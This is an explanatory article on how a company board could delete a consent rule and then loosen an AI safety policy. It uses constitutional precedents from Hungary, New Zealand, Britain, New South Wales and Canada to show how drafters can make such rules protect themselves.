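# How to stop a board from removing other bodies' consent rights before it changes an AI safety policy

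## How a board can remove a veto and then change the policy

In a safety policy, an AI developer sets out how it will handle severe risks from its models: which dangerous abilities it tests for, which safeguards it applies, and when it holds a model back. Developers expect to revise these policies as they learn more about the risks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, the research nonprofit that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

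Whoever can revise a policy can also weaken it. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its policy can promise not to loosen it unless the board of directors and at least one other body agree, such as a trust or a committee of independent experts. This promise is a consent rule, and each body whose agreement it requires is a consenting body. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's nonprofit foundation are possible consenting bodies, though how much either can block is a separate question.

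Suppose a policy commits a developer to stop training any model that passes a certain danger threshold, and a second sentence bars the board from raising the threshold unless a safety committee agrees. On Monday the board deletes the second sentence, which the committee can't block because its veto covers only changes to the threshold. On Tuesday the board raises the threshold. In a two-step removal like this one, the board first uses an easier procedure to repeal or disable the consent rule, then makes the change that the rule guarded against.

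### Single and double entrenchment

Every institution has default rules for changing the law in its charge. The constitutional law paper *Entrenching and Undercutting* (Perry 2015), a summary of and reply to work by the legal scholar Nick Barber, uses "entrenching" for a rule that makes some change harder than the default rules would, and "entrenched" for the rules it guards. An institution can entrench a rule by requiring itself to express a change in a certain form, to deliberate for a certain period, or to get wider agreement, either among its own members or from external bodies. A consent rule requires wider agreement. By default, a majority of a company's directors decides, and the consent rule means that the trust or the committee must agree too.

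Single entrenchment means that a provision makes a rule harder to change, but the provision itself can be changed in the ordinary way. Under double entrenchment, that provision is as hard to change as the rule it protects. Monday's vote succeeded because the committee's veto gave the threshold only single entrenchment. With double entrenchment, the board would have needed the committee's consent to Monday's vote as well, though the two could still have agreed to raise the threshold.

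A clause in the United States Constitution has the same gap. Article V, which governs amendments, provides that no state shall lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. In *Omnipotence and Immutability*, a chapter of a book on rules that amend themselves, the philosopher Suber points out that nothing in the text requires a state's consent to repeal that clause. An ordinary amendment needs ratification by three-quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50. So 38 states might first repeal the clause over another state's objection, then take away that state's senators. Suber finds that the wording does not settle whether this would be lawful, and that there are good policy arguments on both sides.

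Single entrenchment still offers some protection. Changing six provisions of New Zealand's electoral law, including those on the voting age and the term of Parliament, requires either 75 per cent of the House of Representatives or a majority in a national referendum. In a Supreme Court hearing transcript from Courts of New Zealand, a speaker described these provisions as "only singularly entrenched" and argued that Parliament can have its way in the end but must "directly confront what it is doing". That is a fair point about a parliament, which debates in public, but it carries less weight for a company, whose board meets in private. Outsiders may learn that the board has removed a veto only when the new policy appears, if they learn of it at all.

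### The layers of a Delaware company

Whether a board can delete a rule on its own depends on which document contains the rule. A company formed in Delaware, where large American companies usually incorporate, could put the rule in any of several documents.

| Layer | What it is |
| --- | --- |
| Safety policy | The developer's published statement of what it will do about severe risks from its models. Management or the board writes it. |
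| Board resolution | A decision that the directors take by vote and record. |
| Bylaws | The company's internal rules on matters such as meetings, elections and committees. Shareholders can amend them, and often the board can too. |
| Charter | The company's founding document, which Delaware law calls the certificate of incorporation. The company files it with the state. It sets out the classes of shares and their rights. |
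| Shareholder contract | An agreement among shareholders, or between shareholders and the company. It binds the parties to it. |
| Outside trust | An arrangement under which trustees hold property, such as shares, for a purpose or for someone's benefit. It has a founding document of its own, separate from the company's. |
| Statute | The law that the state legislature makes for companies, in Delaware the General Corporation Law. |

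The statute prevails over the charter, and the charter over the bylaws, where they conflict. The contract and the trust are outside this ranking because each has its own parties and its own body of law.

People who draft charters have long known about the two-step removal. Suber writes that a clause requiring a supermajority to change a basic rule "would do little good" unless the clause itself were at least as hard to change. Corporate charters therefore usually apply the same supermajority to the clause as to the rule. A safety policy is a much newer kind of document, and a drafter could follow its usual form without adding this protection.

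### The example company

The example company, which later sections reuse, is a Delaware corporation that builds advanced AI models. Its board has seven directors and decides by majority. A trust holds one special share. A safety committee of three outsiders also decides by majority. The ordinary shareholders have 100 million votes in total.

Two clauses of its safety policy matter here:

> Clause 4. The company will not release a model that gives substantial help to a person trying to build a biological weapon.
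>
> Clause 9. No change that loosens this policy takes effect unless the board, the trust and the safety committee each agree.

The board adopted this policy by resolution and can amend it the same way. The policy is not mentioned in the charter, the bylaws or any contract. The trust and the committee have a say over it only because clause 9 gives them one.

Now four directors want to release a model that clause 4 forbids, and the other three object. If the four proposed changing clause 4 directly, they would win the board vote, but the trust and the committee would refuse consent. So they first move to delete clause 9, and win 4–3. Then they move to amend clause 4 to say that the company will not release such a model "unless a competitor has released a comparable one", and win 4–3 again. By the second vote, no text requires anyone else's agreement, and nobody has asked the trustees, the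 committee or the holders of the 100 million votes.

Changing clause 9 first, in a separate vote, helps the majority. If the four had put both changes into one resolution, the trust could have argued more strongly that clause 9 was still in force when the directors voted on clause 4.

The trust can also argue that deleting clause 9 was itself "a change that loosens this policy", so the first vote needed three consents as well. The majority will answer that the first vote changed only the procedure and left the wording of every safeguard intact. Both readings are arguable. Suber's working assumption is that a protecting clause that does not protect itself can be repealed like any other, though Suber also describes the temptation to read such clauses as protecting themselves by implication, because they serve their purpose badly otherwise. On this wording, the trust has a case if it can find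 a court to hear it. A sentence in clause 9 saying that the clause also protects itself could have avoided the dispute.

Under the policy, loosening clause 4 requires the agreement of four directors, the trust and two members of the committee. But the same four directors can do it alone by voting twice, first to remove the other bodies' consent rights and then to change the clause. A consent rule is only as strong as the easiest procedure for removing it, which here is an ordinary board vote. Clause 4 is therefore less protected than it appears to a reader outside the company, who sees that three bodies must agree. If one of the four directors had voted the other way, both motions would have failed.

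### Who may revise Google's safety policy

Unlike the example company's policy, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no such veto in its revision clause, so nobody would need to remove one before changing the policy. The framework commits Google to a review at least once a year, and more often if Google has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that the company is following it. An updated version "will be reviewed by the appropriate corporate governance bodies". The clause does not name these bodies, and a requirement to review is weaker than a requirement to approve. The clause also does not require anyone outside the company to agree. Elsewhere, the framework provides for involving external parties, "where required or appropriate", to inform and guide Google's approach, which lets them advise but gives them no power to refuse a change.

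This is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, the latest edition that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, lists. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, confirmed in late September that it was still the newest and counted four editions in 23 months, a pace that makes revision routine.

Google has a legitimate reason to keep its framework easy to change. It says the framework rests on early and evolving research. The April edition tightened some provisions, for example by raising the level of security Google recommends for models that reach its critical thresholds for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation. A rule that sent every edit to three bodies would slow down improvements like these too, so the example company's clause 9 covers only changes that loosen the policy.

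That limit can be hard to apply, because people can disagree about what loosens a policy. For example, the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (7 April 2026) changed the measure for models at the critical risk threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", which looks like a loosening. But it also widened the test for reaching the high and critical thresholds. A model now has to "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario rather than "uniquely enable" one, so the framework should cover more models but treat them less strictly. Under a consent rule like clause 9, someone would have to decide whether the changes as a whole needed consent, and a board that made this decision alone could avoid the rule without repealing it. The question doesn't arise for Meta, because its update clause requires confirmation only from two of its own executives, the Director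 of Alignment and Risk and the Chief AI Officer.

### Four ways to defeat a consent rule

A board can defeat a consent rule in four ways, the most direct of which is to repeal it. A drafter who blocks only repeal leaves the other three available. The example company is vulnerable to all four.

1. Repeal it. This is what the four directors did: they deleted clause 9 by the ordinary procedure and then changed clause 4.

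2. Go round it by restructuring. The board leaves clause 9 alone and changes the company instead. It might merge the company into a new one whose policy has no clause 9, or arrange for the trust's special share to convert into an ordinary share, or move the company to a state or country with different law. The ordinary shareholders may have to approve some of these steps, but they are not the body that clause 9 was meant to empower. With the special share converted, the trust would hold one vote beside 100 million others.

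3. Change who sits on the consenting bodies, or who votes in them. If the board appoints the safety committee, it can replace two of the three members and obtain the committee's agreement by two votes to one. Shares allow a similar move. Suppose the special share's consent came from a class vote, a separate vote of the holders of one class of shares. The trust holds the only share in its class today. If the charter lets the board issue two more to a friendly investor, the trust has one vote in three. Every word of clause 9 remains in place, and all three bodies duly agree.

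4. Leave nobody able to enforce it. The board might simply loosen clause 4 and ignore clause 9. Somebody then has to find out, have the legal right to bring a claim, and have the money and the will to pursue it. The three committee members may have no contract with the company that a court would enforce. The trustees may depend on the company for their information or their budget. The ordinary shareholders may well have standing to sue over some breaches of duty by the directors, but a looser policy could raise the value of their shares, and then they would have little reason to complain.

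## Checking whether a consent rule protects itself

Testing a consent rule involves finding the provision that imposes the special procedure and checking what procedure is needed to repeal that provision. The rule fails the test if the repeal procedure is easier than the special procedure, as in the example company, where an ordinary board resolution can repeal clause 9.

The answer to the second question may be in another document. Clause 9 doesn't cover its own repeal, so a reader has to check for a general clause on amendments, and then check whatever gave the board the power to adopt the policy. If neither sets a different procedure, the default procedure in company law applies.

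A reader also has to check whether the required majority is a share of the votes cast, the members present or the whole membership. *Constitutional Amendment Procedures* (Böckenförde 2014), a guide for people who draft constitutions, gives the example of a 100-member body in which 60 vote for a proposal, 20 vote against and 20 abstain. The proposal has more than two-thirds of the votes cast but falls short of two-thirds of the membership, which would be 67. If the example company's board counted only the directors present, and four of the seven were enough to hold a meeting, three directors could delete clause 9.

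Constitution drafters know about this weakness, and Böckenförde lists the provision on amendments among those that typically require a stricter procedure to amend. New South Wales put a rule in its constitution that expressly covered its own repeal, while Hungary, New Zealand and the United Kingdom each had a special procedure that did not cover its own repeal.

### Hungary's four-fifths clause

Until 2012 Hungary had a constitution that dated from 1949, though Parliament had rewritten most of it when communist rule ended. Parliament had a single chamber of 386 members and could amend the constitution with the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 258. The copy of the constitution on ConstitutionNet, an online library for constitution drafters, shows that some ordinary laws, including the law on legislative procedure, needed only two-thirds of the members present.

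In 1995 Parliament added a clause requiring four-fifths of all members, or 309, to approve the detailed rules for preparing a new constitution. The governing parties at the time held more than two-thirds of the seats and could have written a new constitution alone. The clause was their promise to involve part of the opposition.

The clause failed the test because nothing in it required 309 votes for its own repeal, so 258 members could repeal it like any other article of the constitution.

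Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democratic ally won 263 seats in the April 2010 election, five more than they needed to amend the constitution but 46 fewer than the four-fifths clause required. In July 2010 Parliament deleted the clause by the ordinary amendment procedure. On 18 April 2011 it adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44 with one abstention, and the new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012. The two-thirds majority also amended the old constitution 12 times after the election.

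The 262 votes met the two-thirds threshold but were 47 short of four-fifths. However, the four-fifths clause covered the rules for preparing a constitution, not the final vote on one. Had it stayed in force, the opposition could have used it earlier, when Parliament decided who would draft the text and how.

Some defenders of the process argue that Parliament added the clause for a drafting project of the 1994–98 term, and that it lapsed when that term ended. If they are right, the vote of July 2010 only removed a clause that no longer had any effect, and Hungary is a weaker example of two-step removal. But the clause was still in the published constitution in 2010, and the new majority chose to delete it rather than rely on the argument that it had lapsed. When a consent rule is written for one project, people can later claim that it ended with the project. Drafters could prevent that by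 stating how long the rule lasts.

A court review of Parliament's procedure would not have helped the opposition much. Under a 2013 amendment, in the text published by the Hungarian Government, a president who finds that the procedural requirements for adopting or amending the Fundamental Law were not met refers the matter to the Constitutional Court. A court with that task in 2010 would have found that the July vote met the written requirement for amendments, a two-thirds majority. To stop the repeal, the judges would have had to find an unwritten requirement that only a four-fifths vote could remove the four-fifths clause.

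### New Zealand's section 268

New Zealand has had a similar gap since 1956, and no government has used it. Section 268 of the Electoral Act 1993 requires a 75 per cent vote or a referendum to change six provisions, but section 268 is not one of the six. In a House of 120 members, 61 could therefore vote to repeal the section and then vote to lengthen the term of Parliament or raise the voting age, changes that now need 90 votes or a referendum.

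The drafters left this gap on purpose. *Does Content Count?* (Oakley, 2024), a study of entrenchment in New Zealand, traces the section to the Electoral Act 1956, which Parliament passed unanimously. Parliament had abolished its upper house in 1950, and members worried about what a single chamber might do to the electoral rules. But they also held the traditional view that no Parliament can legally bind a later one, so they thought the special majority would have only moral and political force. They didn't make the section protect itself because a court might then have had to decide whether a later majority could repeal it anyway.

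Parliament has still mostly treated the rule as binding. In 1975 the Speaker, who presides over the House, ruled that it would be "strictly applied". When an amendment on the size of electorates then won only a simple majority, the Speaker declared that it had failed. Governments have also used the referendum route. Te Ara, New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, records two referendums on whether to lengthen Parliament's three-year term. In the first, in 1967, 68 per cent of voters chose to keep the three-year term. New Zealand's Chief Electoral Officer told Canadian parliamentarians that, by tradition, voters confirm any fundamental change to the electoral system (openparliament.ca, 2016).

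A 2022 vote shows how the rule works. The Labour government wanted to let Māori voters move between the general and Māori electoral rolls at almost any time. One clause of its bill changed a guarded provision, so the Speaker, Adrian Rurawhe, announced that the clause would need 90 votes. According to the public broadcaster RNZ, that meant Labour needed the support of its main opponent, the National Party. National worried that people would switch rolls for tactical reasons, especially before by-elections. The government tightened the bill, National agreed to support it, and nobody voted against the clause. The party whose votes the government needed got a better bill, which is the purpose of a consent rule. Paul Goldsmith, a National member, said cynics believed the government had listened only because of the 75 per cent rule, but he thought the minister genuinely wanted wide support.

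Several things help to explain why governments obey a rule that they could repeal with 61 votes:

- The large parties prefer to change electoral law by broad agreement. Each also expects to be in opposition at some point, when it will want the rule in place.
- The Speaker has the job of making sure that the House meets its legal requirements. Rurawhe explained that in cases of doubt a Speaker tends to choose the approach least likely to bring the validity of a law before a court.
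- The legal risk has grown. In a Supreme Court case of 2018, *Ngaronoa v Attorney-General*, the government's own lawyer, the Solicitor-General, conceded that an Act passed in breach of section 268 would have no effect. The court did not decide the point but remarked that the "pendulum has swung in favour of enforceability".
- Outsiders watch. In November 2022 Parliament accepted a Green Party proposal to entrench a ban on privatising water services, with a threshold of 60 per cent. Critics objected to entrenching a disputed policy in this way, and Parliament reversed the decision within weeks.

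People can follow a consent rule and still disagree about what it covers. In 2010 New Zealand's Parliament passed an Act that stopped sentenced prisoners from voting, by a bare majority. It proceeded as if the 75 per cent majority required to change certain protected provisions did not apply. The applicants in *Taylor v AG* argued that the Act was invalid because it changed one of those provisions. A board that decides for itself what loosens a policy could avoid a consent rule in the same way, by treating a change as one the rule does not cover.

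No New Zealand court has decided whether a simple majority could validly repeal section 268 itself. Oakley argues that the section probably implicitly bars this, and relies on what British judges wrote about a similar gap in the Parliament Acts.

### The Parliament Acts and the Jackson case

Before 1911 every British bill needed the agreement of both the elected House of Commons and the House of Lords, most of whose members had inherited their seats. The Parliament Act 1911 allowed a bill to become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passed it in three successive sessions over at least two years. Perry calls a rule like this "undercutting", the opposite of entrenching, because it makes change easier than the default procedure does.

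Section 2(1) of the Act excludes some bills from the easier route, including any bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years. The Lords keep their veto over such a bill, which protects against a Commons majority that wants to postpone the next election. But the Act does not exclude bills that amend the Act itself. The Commons could therefore try to use the easier route twice, first to delete the exception and then to postpone the election.

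Politicians considered this before the 1911 Act passed. Liberal and Conservative leaders met in private in 1910 to settle the powers of the Lords, and the Liberals were willing to exempt "the Act which is to embody this agreement" from the easier procedure. The talks failed and the exemption never reached the bill. On 24 April 1911 the Commons voted down an amendment that would have protected the procedure itself by excluding any "Bill for modifying this Act". The Commons did accept the exception the Lords had added for bills prolonging Parliament.

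The next Labour government with a large majority used the gap, though not to postpone an election. The Parliament Act 1949 cut the three sessions to two and the two years to one. The Lords rejected the bill, which amended the 1911 Act, and the Commons used that same Act to pass it without them.

The courts considered whether the 1949 Act was valid only after Parliament banned hunting with dogs in 2004, again without the Lords' consent. Supporters of hunting argued that the Commons could not use a limited power to enlarge that same power, so the 1949 Act was invalid and the hunting ban was too. The country's highest court was then a committee of judges in the House of Lords. In *Jackson and others v. Her Majesty's Attorney General* (2005), all nine judges on the panel held both Acts valid.

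That settled the case. Most of the judges also discussed whether the Commons could delete the exception for prolonging Parliament and then prolong Parliament, but the decision didn't depend on the answer. Lawyers call such remarks obiter, and later courts may consider them but need not follow them.

Lord Bingham thought the two steps would be lawful, although he called the point academic. An Act passed by the easier route is a full Act of Parliament. Section 2(1) allows that route for "any" public bill outside the listed exceptions, and a bill to delete one of those exceptions is not on the list. Bingham added that Parliament in 1911 could not have meant a government deadlocked with the Lords on this point to resort to creating new peers to outvote them, because the whole purpose of the Act was to make that threat unnecessary.

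Lord Nicholls disagreed. The House of Lords Library's *The Parliament Act 1949* (2005), which summarises each judge's opinion, quotes his view that the express exclusion implies a similar exclusion for laws "aimed at achieving the same result by two steps rather than one". Otherwise, he reasoned, anyone could easily defeat what Parliament had expressly intended. Lord Hope called the two steps an "obvious device" and thought a court could declare them invalid just as it could a direct breach.

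The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Section 2 of the Parliament Act 1911* (2019), a guide for the lawyers who draft government bills, goes through the nine judges one by one:

| Could the Commons do it in two steps? | Judges | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Bingham | 1 |
| No | Nicholls, Steyn, Hope, Hale, Carswell | 5 |
| Left open | Rodger, Brown, Walker | 3 |

Three judges left the question open. Lord Rodger accepted that the literal words seemed to allow a bill deleting the exception, but wanted to hear full argument before agreeing that the House of Lords' consent was unnecessary. Lord Brown was not prepared to approve such a use of the Act in advance. Lord Walker expressed no view. Even the Attorney General, whose argument Lord Bingham accepted, acknowledged that the opposite view might have to prevail.

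The majority's position is hard to reconcile with the rest of the decision. The same judges accepted that the Commons could use section 2 to change the timetable in section 2. The exception is in the same subsection as the timetable, so it is not obvious why the Commons could change one and not the other. *The definition of Parliament after Jackson*, a journal article, argues that the logic of the case allows the two steps and that the majority did not fully explain why it thought otherwise.

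Nicholls's opinion gives the best available answer. Parliament had expressly barred the use of the easier procedure for one subject, so a court could infer that indirect methods were barred too. Parliament had not protected the timetable in this way. Lady Hale went further. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel quotes her as reasoning that Parliament, "not having excepted a bill to modify the procedure", must have authorised the use of the procedure for that purpose.

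This matters to anyone who hopes a court will fill a gap in a consent rule. Five judges thought the Lords had kept their veto over one named subject, but the Lords lost half of their power to delay everything else. Suppose clause 9 gave the safety committee a veto over changes to clause 4 and the right to delay any other change by a year. A court that reasoned like the majority in *Jackson* might stop the board from deleting the veto but let it cut the year to a week. Lord Carswell mentioned a similar change, cutting the Lords' delay to a minimal period, and could not say definitely whether the Act allowed it.

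In December 2000 Lord Donaldson, a former judge, tried to close the gap with a bill under which only an Act passed by both Houses in the normal way could amend the Parliament Acts. In his notes on the bill, he warned that the Commons could otherwise "pave the way" for extending Parliament's term by amending the 1911 Act first. The bill did not become law. The exception is still in force, according to the Hansard Society's guide *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024, updated January 2026). Governments have used section 2 to pass seven Acts since 1911, none of which changed the exception. Parliament extended its own term during both world wars, with the agreement of both Houses.

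### Relying on convention or on a court

New Zealand's experience is the best evidence that a convention can protect a rule that does not protect itself. The convention has lasted since 1956, through many changes of government. Hungary's clause also survived for a time through restraint alone, since the governing parties that added it in 1995 had enough seats to repeal it but left it in place. The 2010 majority had fewer seats, 263, and repealed the clause within three months of the election. The written protection was the same in both periods, so the results differed because the two majorities wanted different things.

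A company can expect less restraint from its board than New Zealand can from its House of Representatives. The parties in the House take turns in government, so each has a selfish reason to keep a rule that will protect it when it loses power. The trust and the safety committee never take over the board's seats, so the directors do not expect to need the committee's protection. A board also has no Speaker with a duty to announce that a motion lacks the required votes. A general counsel or a dissenting director might raise the point, but the four directors could replace the counsel and outvote the director.

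A convention is also most likely to come under strain while it is new. Commercial pressure to loosen a safety policy could arrive before anyone has formed a habit of asking for consent. A company that wants this habit should follow the full procedure even for small, uncontroversial changes, as New Zealand did for the electoral rolls, so that skipping it later looks like a break with practice.

*Jackson* gives the trust a respectable argument that a court should imply the missing protection. The two votes on Monday and Tuesday are an "obvious device" in Lord Hope's sense, and a court could hold that the veto over loosening clause 4 also covers deleting the veto itself. But the argument rests on five non-binding opinions about elections. Lord Rodger was reluctant to allow the two steps partly because prolonging Parliament could undermine the democratic basis of British government. A Delaware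 court reading a company's policy would have less reason to imply a protection that the text doesn't state.

The Parliament Act also differs from clause 9 in structure. Oakley points out that the Act created an alternative to the ordinary way of making law and left the ordinary way intact. The judges who wanted to protect the exception were therefore limiting only the alternative. Clause 9, by contrast, restricts the board's ordinary power to amend its own resolutions, and a court may be slower to find unwritten limits on an ordinary power than on a special one.

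Courts can also rule very late. The highest court upheld the 1949 Act 56 years after Parliament passed it, when governments had already used its shorter timetable for four more Acts. Lord Hope did not think a court could ignore the fact that both main parties and both Houses had come to accept the new timetable. If a trust does not object to the deletion of clause 9 and waits to see whether the board will loosen anything, a judge may similarly treat its silence as acceptance. The trust's best chance is to object in writing to the first vote, and to challenge that vote in court if it can, before the directors hold the second.

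## Writing a consent rule that protects itself

The trust would be in a stronger position if it could point to a sentence in clause 9 rather than ask a judge to imply one. New South Wales, an Australian state, put such a sentence in its constitution in 1929. Within ten weeks of the sentence taking effect, both houses of the state's Parliament had passed a bill to repeal it without following the procedure it required, and the courts stopped the bill.

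Drafters in Australia had reason to include the sentence. The judgments in the High Court of Australia's *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v Trethowan* (1931) describe two older rules that lacked such a sentence. New South Wales's first constitution, of 1855, required special majorities to change the state's upper house, but not to repeal that requirement. Lord John Russell, the British minister who sent the constitution out, noted that the new legislature could repeal the requirement by simple majorities, and the legislature repealed it in 1857. Queensland required a two-thirds majority for changes to its upper house until 1908, when its Parliament removed the requirement in the same way.

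### Section 7A and the two bills of 1930

New South Wales had an elected lower house and an upper house, the Legislative Council, whose members the Governor appointed for life. Section 7A set out what had to happen before anyone could abolish the Council or alter its constitution or powers:

1. Both houses pass the bill, then wait at least two months.
2. The bill goes to a referendum.
3. If a majority of those voting approve, the bill goes to the Governor for royal assent, the last step in making a law.

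Subsection 6 gave the Council double entrenchment by applying the same steps to "any Bill for the repeal or amendment of this section". It also listed eight other sections of the constitution that Parliament could still amend without a referendum.

A Labor government under Jack Lang took office after an election in October 1930 and wanted to abolish the Council. Two bills then passed both houses, the first to repeal section 7A and the second to abolish the Council. Neither went to the voters. As Justice Dixon later explained, once the first bill became law, the second could go straight to the Governor.

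The Council itself introduced both bills. Justice Rich thought it did so because it believed that neither could lawfully receive assent without a referendum. Passing them left the courts to decide a question of law.

Two members of the Council sued the state's ministers and the Council's President, whose job was to present the bills to the Governor. The ministers refused to promise to hold the bills back, so a judge granted a temporary injunction. On 23 December 1930, 13 days after the lower house passed the repeal bill, the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–1 that neither bill could go to the Governor until the voters had approved it, and granted injunctions to enforce the ruling.

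### How the judges divided

The ministers argued that one parliament cannot bind the next. The judges applied section 5 of a British statute, the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865. It gave a colonial legislature full power to make laws about its own "constitution, powers, and procedure", as long as it passed them in the "manner and form" that the law then in force required. In March 1931 the High Court held by 3–2 that a referendum was part of the manner and form of making a law.

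Rich, in the majority, read "manner and form" as covering every step that turns a proposal into a law, including steps outside Parliament. His second ground was that everyone accepted that the legislature could create a third chamber, and he saw no reason why it could not also make the voters part of the legislature for one kind of bill. Justice Starke reasoned that the legislature was subordinate and had only the powers that British Acts gave it, on the terms those Acts set. Dixon agreed with the result but held that section 5 let a legislature restrict itself only by laying down how later laws must be made.

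Chief Justice Gavan Duffy dissented. He accepted that section 7A was valid, but thought the authority that had imposed the referendum could remove it. In his view, the legislature of 1929 could not take powers away from the legislature of 1930. He also thought "manner and form" covered only acts of the legislature, not a vote by outsiders.

Justice McTiernan, the other dissenter, argued that calling something a "manner" does not make it one. He imagined a law that barred people from altering a will until a majority of their next of kin had approved the change in a secret ballot. Such a law would take away the power to make a will, whatever its drafters called it. In his view, section 7A took away the legislature's power in the same way.

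McTiernan's objection applies to any consent rule that involves an outside body. If the trust can refuse consent forever, the board has lost some of its power rather than just agreed how to use it. The majority answered that British law allowed the legislature to accept that loss.

The ministers appealed to the Privy Council in London, then the final court for such cases. It dismissed the appeal in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932). The judges read the grant of power in section 5 together with its proviso. They held that the words "manner and form" were wide enough to cover a referendum, and they saw no difference between a bill to repeal a law and any other bill. A repeal bill that skipped the referendum would not have been a valid Act even if the Governor had signed it.

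The rule still allowed change when the voters agreed to it. In 1933 they approved a bill to reform the Council, with 51.5 per cent in favour. In 1961 a government asked them to abolish it, and 57.6 per cent voted against.

### The higher law behind the rule

Section 7A held because subsection 6 also required a referendum to repeal the section itself, and section 5 of the 1865 Act obliged the legislature to comply. The legislature could not repeal section 5, because the British Parliament had enacted it. Without section 5, the judges would have had to answer Gavan Duffy's point that a later legislature has the same powers as an earlier one.

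Dixon considered what would happen to a similar rule in Britain, where no law ranks above an Act of Parliament. He thought that if someone sued before the monarch assented to the repeal, the courts would have to declare it unlawful to present the bill for assent. He left open what they should do after assent. So even a rule with no higher law behind it may be enforceable in the short time between the vote and the change taking effect.

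Australia replaced section 5 in 1986. Section 6 of the new law, in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Australia Act 1986* (1985), keeps the phrase "manner and form" and makes a state law of "no force or effect" if Parliament does not follow the required procedure. But section 6 applies only to laws about the "constitution, powers or procedure" of the state's Parliament. A state that required a referendum to change its mining law, for example, could not rely on section 6 to enforce that requirement.

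A mining dispute tested how far the section reaches. Western Australia had made an agreement with two companies, and clause 32 let the parties vary it by consent, subject to a veto by either house of Parliament. In 2020 Parliament passed an Act that changed the agreement's effect without the companies' consent. They argued that clause 32 was a manner and form requirement, and lost. Twomey (2021), in *Manner and form mysteries highlighted but unresolved in Mineralogy v WA*, takes section 6 apart to show what a claimant needs:

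- The requirement must concern how Parliament makes a law. It must not give the power to make laws to someone else.
- A law must impose it. A contract alone is not enough.
- It must apply to laws that Parliament itself makes.

All the judges decided the case on the last condition. Clause 32 set out how the parties could vary their agreement, but the court refused to read it as the only way to change the agreement's effect. A drafter who wants a procedure to be exclusive must therefore state that no other procedure can be used.

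Twomey also thinks that a requirement for a company's consent fails the first condition. Voters already have a constitutional role in choosing Parliament, so a court can treat them as part of it for a referendum, but it is hard to see a mining company that way. A trust or a committee of outsiders looks more like the mining company than the voters, so a board that wanted to escape its consent rule could argue that an earlier board had given away a power it was supposed to keep.

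### Canada's unanimity requirement

In New South Wales, repealing the rule was exactly as hard as abolishing the Council. Canada made it harder to change its amendment procedures than to make most of the amendments they govern. An ordinary amendment needs the consent of the federal Parliament and of at least seven of the ten provinces, which together must have at least half the population of all the provinces. Section 41 of the Constitution Act 1982 lists subjects that need the consent of all ten, including the monarchy and the composition of the Supreme Court. Item (e) on the list is "an amendment to this Part", which covers the amendment procedures, including section 41 itself.

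Without item (e), seven provinces might have taken the Supreme Court off the list and then changed its composition over the objections of the other three.

Item (e) also protects a body that takes part in amendments. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Canada advised that abolishing the Senate, the upper house of the federal Parliament, would need the consent of all ten provinces. One reason was that the Senate has a role in the amendment procedures, so abolishing it would change them. A company could likewise treat abolishing a consenting body as a change to the consent rule.

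The disadvantage is that one province can block reform for everyone. The Meech Lake Accord, which would have changed the amendment procedures among other things, lapsed in 1990 because Manitoba and Newfoundland had not approved it by the deadline. The example company would gain little from a stricter requirement of this kind, because clause 9 already requires all three bodies to agree to a loosening. The company could make clause 9 harder to change only by adding a fourth body.

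### Three ways to guard the clause

A drafter can protect clause 9 by making it name itself, adding a second clause to guard it, or writing a general clause that covers the whole policy. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* provides terms for comparing these options. A clause that guards another clause but not itself is "irreflexive". A clause that guards only itself has "immediate" self-entrenchment, which would be useless here because it would leave clause 4 unprotected. A clause that guards both itself and something else has "mediate" self-entrenchment.

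A consent rule can protect itself by adding a few words: "No change to clause 4 or to this clause takes effect unless…". The board then cannot delete either clause without the required consent. This is called mediate self-entrenchment, and Section 7A worked this way. The legal philosopher Alf Ross objected that a rule cannot logically apply to itself, but the Privy Council enforced Section 7A even though it did so.

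Adding a second clause to protect clause 9 is weaker than making clause 9 protect itself. Suppose clause 10 says that nobody may change clause 9 without the three consents. Clause 10 doesn't restrict changes to itself, so the four directors can vote to delete clause 10, then delete clause 9, and then amend clause 4. If a clause 11 protected clause 10, they would need only one more vote. The last clause in any such chain is unprotected unless an earlier clause covers it. If clause 9 also applied to changes to clause 10, each would protect the other.

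New Mexico's constitution has a chain of this kind. Section 5 of its article on amendments lets only a special convention change section 1, but has no rule about changes to section 5 itself. In 1970 the state's Attorney General advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal section 5. Suber records three attempts to repeal it, in 1965, 1970 and 1971, but none won enough support.

A general clause, such as "No change to this policy takes effect unless…", protects itself because it is part of the policy. It also covers every provision, so the drafter cannot leave one out by mistake. Canada's use of "this Part" works in the same way. But a general clause would also send harmless edits to all three bodies, which is why the original clause 9 covers only changes that loosen the policy. That limit created the gap, because deleting clause 9 arguably loosens nothing. The safest design keeps the limit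 for the rest of the policy but requires consent for any change to clause 9 itself.

### Covering every kind of change

Even a clause that covers itself can fail if its verb is too narrow. An electoral law in Western Australia required a majority of all the members of each house for any bill to "amend this Act". In December 2001 the government put two bills through the upper house with only a majority of the members present. One repealed the Act, and the other put new electoral rules in a different Act. In *Attorney-General (WA) v Marquet* (2003), the government argued before the High Court of Australia that "amend" did not include repeal.

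The government lost 5–1, according to the High Court of Australia's summary of the *Marquet* case. The court held that "amend" included "repeal" and that Parliament had to comply. But one of the five judges in the court below had accepted the government's reading. She thought that the repeal bill could lawfully go to the Governor, and that the two-step removal would work if that bill received assent before the second one was dealt with. A drafter can avoid the argument by writing "repeal" and "replace" into the clause. The clause also needs to name suspension and waiver, which fit the word "amend" even less well because they leave the text unchanged.

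People can also change what a clause does by amending a different provision. In New Mexico, the protected section 1 let the legislature propose amendments at "any regular session". In 1964 the state amended another article to create sessions in even-numbered years and limit their business to a list that left out constitutional amendments. One Attorney General concluded that this had changed section 1, although nobody had called a convention. His successor said that section 1 had not changed, because "regular session" had always meant the sessions in odd-numbered years. Both concluded that the legislature could not propose amendments in even-numbered years.

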